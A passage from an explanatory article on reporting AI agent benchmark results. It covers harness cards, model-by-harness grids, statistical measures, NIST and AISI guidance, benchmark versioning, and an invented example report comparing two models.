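| Context | Size limit, summaries, retrieval, memory | 32,000 tokens, summaries of old steps, retrieval of the five most relevant |
| Scheduling | Agent loop, stopping, retries, rollback | Up to three attempts per failed call, rollback by up to three saved states |
| Observability | Logs and saved states | Full logs, ten saved states |
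| Verification | Checks on outputs and on the work | Self-checks, output validation, detection of anomalies |
| Governance | Permissions, side effects, human approval | Permissions from an approved list |

A reader comparing two such cards can see that one harness summarized old steps and the other didn't. But if the harnesses differ in five layers, the reader can't tell from the cards which difference changed the score. A short card can also leave out something important. The published example doesn't mention network access, even though Zhang and colleagues list it as a required field and agents with internet access can sometimes copy a published solution.

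The card covers the harness but not the rest of the configuration. Moghadasi and Ghaderi offer a file format that records some of what is missing, including the grader's version, the number of attempts per task, the tokens used, and a count of failures by type. It also records the date of the run, because a company can serve a new model under an old name. It identifies the container by a digest, a code computed from the image's contents, because a tag such as "latest" can later point to a different image. The harness can write this file automatically after every run. That seems more likely to work than asking evaluators to fill in another form, because Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements in the papers they audited.

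### The smallest useful grid

For evaluators who can't test many combinations of models and harnesses, Zhang and colleagues set the minimum at two of each. The tasks and their order, the environment, the grading script, the model settings and the stopping rules stay the same. The harnesses must differ in at least one layer in a way that should affect results, such as how they handle errors.

Suppose model A scores 60% in the first harness and 66% in the second, while model B scores 62% and 61%. B leads by 2 points in the first harness and A leads by 5 in the second, so changing the harness shifts the gap by 7 points. If each gap has a standard error of 2 points and the errors are independent, the shift has a standard error of 2.8 points and a 95% interval of 1.5 to 12.5. This is good evidence that the change of harness affects the two models differently. B's lead in the first harness, however,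 could be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting harness variance and model variance, their ratio, the number of ranking reversals, and a measure called partial eta squared:

η²ₚ = SS(interaction) / ( SS(interaction) + SS(error) ).

SS is a sum of squared deviations, and the error term comes from differences between repeated runs. With only one run per combination, there is no error term, so the formula gives 1 whenever there is any interaction. The measure is easy to misread even with repeated runs. It is 0.92 for the run-level scores in Zhang and colleagues' own grid, although the interaction accounts for only about a tenth of the variation among the nine average scores. The value is high because the repeated runs agreed so closely. Zhang and colleagues warn that the measure is biased upwards in small grids. The shift in the gap, reported in points with its interval, is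 easier to understand.

### Results for each question

Miller advises evaluators who compare models to publish the paired differences, their standard errors and the correlation between the models' scores. Readers can also calculate the standard error of a paired difference from the correlation and the two models' separate standard errors. A table with the result for every question is even better, because readers can use it to compare any two models in it, group related questions and drop faulty ones. Evaluators who want to keep the questions private can publish the results under anonymous question numbers.

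Reporting several results per question also shows how much a model's results vary on the same question. In an example from Keller and colleagues, a group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks. On the set about tables of data, the models tended to give consistent results on any one question but did much better on some questions than on others. On the set about logical arguments, their answers to the same question varied more. This information helps someone trying to fix the failures, because failures that recur on the same questions are easier to track down.

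### Official guidance

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a voluntary draft guide in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that the guide recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against claims that go beyond what a benchmark covers. The guide also suggests that evaluators consider publishing question-level results, and describes releasing transcripts, the full records of what an agent did, as an emerging practice.

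In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University argue that repeated attempts at each task should be a basic requirement. They object that the draft treats repeats mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They run every task five times themselves, because two agents with the same average score may fail differently, one on the same tasks every time and the other on different tasks in each run. Their argument is strong for tests of agents that will work unsupervised. If a test only compares averages, spending the same money on new tasks is usually better.

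In a separate NIST report, Keller and colleagues ask evaluators to state whether a score describes the fixed benchmark or the wider population of similar questions. The usual formula for the score's uncertainty interval suits the wider population but gives too wide an interval for performance on the fixed set.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes the UK and the US, published guidance asking evaluators to document every change they try during tuning, keep full logs of the tested model and any judge model, and record the provider and exact code version. The network also suggests comparing early results with published scores, since a large discrepancy may mean the provider is serving the model badly. The guidance doesn't formally cover tests of agents, but the network says many of the practices apply to them. It also notes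 that the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for evaluations to be demonstrably reproducible.

The UK's AISI puts more weight on reading what agents did. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* warns that a pass rate alone can hide software bugs and poor elicitation. AISI has also released optstop, a tool that keeps running an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough. This can save a lot of computing, but the report should state the stopping rule. An evaluator who stops as soon as one model's lead is statistically significant will too often report a lead that isn't real. Stopping at a chosen level of precision largely avoids this.

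### Version numbers that say what to redo

Terminal-Bench now gives each release a number with three parts, and the part that changes tells evaluators what to do with their old results.

| Part that changes | What the maintainers changed | What to do with old results |
|---|---|---|
| First (3.0.0 to 4.0.0) | Tasks, prompts, tools or the agent's resources | Rerun the agents |
| Second (4.0.0 to 4.1.0) | The grader | Regrade the saved outputs |
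| Third (4.0.0 to 4.0.1) | Documentation and other details | Reuse the scores |

The August 2026 release was numbered 4.0 rather than 3.1 because it changed the resource limits, fixed 19 tasks and removed eight. Every current model had solved two of the eight in all five attempts. Removing such tasks lowers every model's percentage, which is one reason not to compare scores on 4.0 with scores on 3.0.

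The scheme works only if evaluators save everything the grader needs, which for an agent can mean the whole final state of its container. It also relies on the maintainers' judgment about what counts as a detail. For example, they put pinning an external software package to its current version in the "reuse" category. If the package had already changed between two models' runs, those models were run on slightly different tests under the same version number.

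Other benchmarks may use the same three-part version format differently. The international network's guidance uses the third part for bug fixes, and a bug fix in a grader can change scores. Benchmark developers should therefore explain what their version numbers mean.

### Whether to doubt leads under three points

Anthropic tested how memory and processing power affect scores and concluded that leaderboard gaps below 3 percentage points "deserve skepticism until the eval configuration is documented and matched". Moderate changes in these resources moved the Terminal-Bench 2.0 score by almost 2 points. Anthropic adds this to the ordinary statistical uncertainty, which it puts at 1 to 2 points.

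The estimate of statistical error is too low for most leaderboard entries. If a model scores 60% with five attempts at each of the 89 tasks, the binomial formula gives a standard error of 2.3 points and a 95% interval of plus or minus 4.6 points. Narrowing that to plus or minus 2 points would take about 26 attempts per task. A 3-point lead on this benchmark can therefore be due to chance even when the setups match exactly.

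Anthropic's 3-point rule covers only one kind of mismatch. The same model's scores often differ by 5 to 10 points between two reasonable harnesses, so 3 points is much too low a threshold when each model ran in a different harness. A 2-point lead can be convincing if both models answered the same several thousand questions in the same setup. This is consistent with Anthropic's rule, which applies only to unmatched setups.

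The 3-point rule helps readers doubt small leads, but it doesn't show that larger ones are real. A better check is to add the margin of error to the largest shift that the known mismatch could plausibly cause, then compare the total with the lead. For example, if a model leads by 8 points, the 95% interval extends 4 points on either side, and the difference in harnesses could account for 5 points, the total is 9 points, so the lead could disappear even though it is well above 3.

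### A model report

The following report compares two hypothetical models, A and B, at three hint levels. All its figures are invented. A software company needs to decide which model to use in its existing harness to repair faults.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 400 repair tasks from 400 different projects, benchmark version 2.1.0 |
| Models | A and B through their developers' own services, 3–14 November 2026, at the recommended temperature and high reasoning effort |
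| Harness | The company's harness, version 3.2, for both models, with a Harness Card and container digests attached |
| Prompt | One prompt for both models, the best of ten by their average score on 100 other tasks |
| Hints | Level 0: none. Level 1: the file that contains the fault. Level 2: the file and a one-sentence explanation of the cause. Two engineers wrote the hints before any runs |
| Limits per attempt | Two hours, 5 million tokens, no internet access, 8 GB of guaranteed memory, kill limit of 24 GB |
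| Runs | Five per task, model and hint level (12,000 attempts), each with a fresh context and container |
| Seeds | Environment seeds 1 to 5 for both models at every level. The services don't let users set sampling seeds |
| Pairing | By task and environment seed. The analysis averages the five differences for each task, then calculates the standard error across the 400 averages |
| Grader | Test suite version 2.1.0 for every attempt |
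| Grader errors | Blind review of 150 accepted and 150 rejected outputs from each model. Wrongly accepted: 2 for A, 3 for B. Wrongly rejected: 4 for A, 5 for B |
| Excluded runs | 84 attempts hit a provider or container fault (45 for A, 39 for B). The team reran all 84 and excluded four that failed again. Counting those four as failures would lower no score by more than 0.2 points |
| Counted as failures | Timeouts, refusals and attempts that ran out of tokens |

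The next table gives A's lead over B in percentage points, with 95% intervals. A negative lead means that B scored higher.

| Hint level | A | B | A's lead | A's lead, corrected for grader errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.0% | 36.0% | 7.0 (4.1 to 9.9) | 6.5 (2.6 to 10.5) |
| 1 | 53.0% | 51.0% | 2.0 (−0.9 to 4.9) | 1.9 (−1.9 to 5.7) |
| 2 | 62.0% | 68.5% | −6.5 (−9.4 to −3.6) | −6.0 (−9.7 to −2.2) |

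The correction subtracts the estimated share of wrongly accepted outputs from each score and adds the estimated share of wrongly rejected ones. It assumes the grader's error rates are the same at every hint level. The corrected intervals are wider because the review found only 14 errors in 600 outputs, too few to estimate the rates precisely. The leads at levels 0 and 2 remain significant after Holm's correction for three comparisons. Between those levels, the uncorrected gap moved by 13.5 points in B's favour (9.8 to 17.2).

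The data support the conclusion that, in this harness and under these limits, A repairs more faults without hints and B repairs more when the prompt gives both the file and the cause. They don't show which model is better when the prompt gives only the file. Extending the comparison to other harnesses would require testing both models across a grid of harnesses, and finding the most that either model can do would require tuning the setup for each model.
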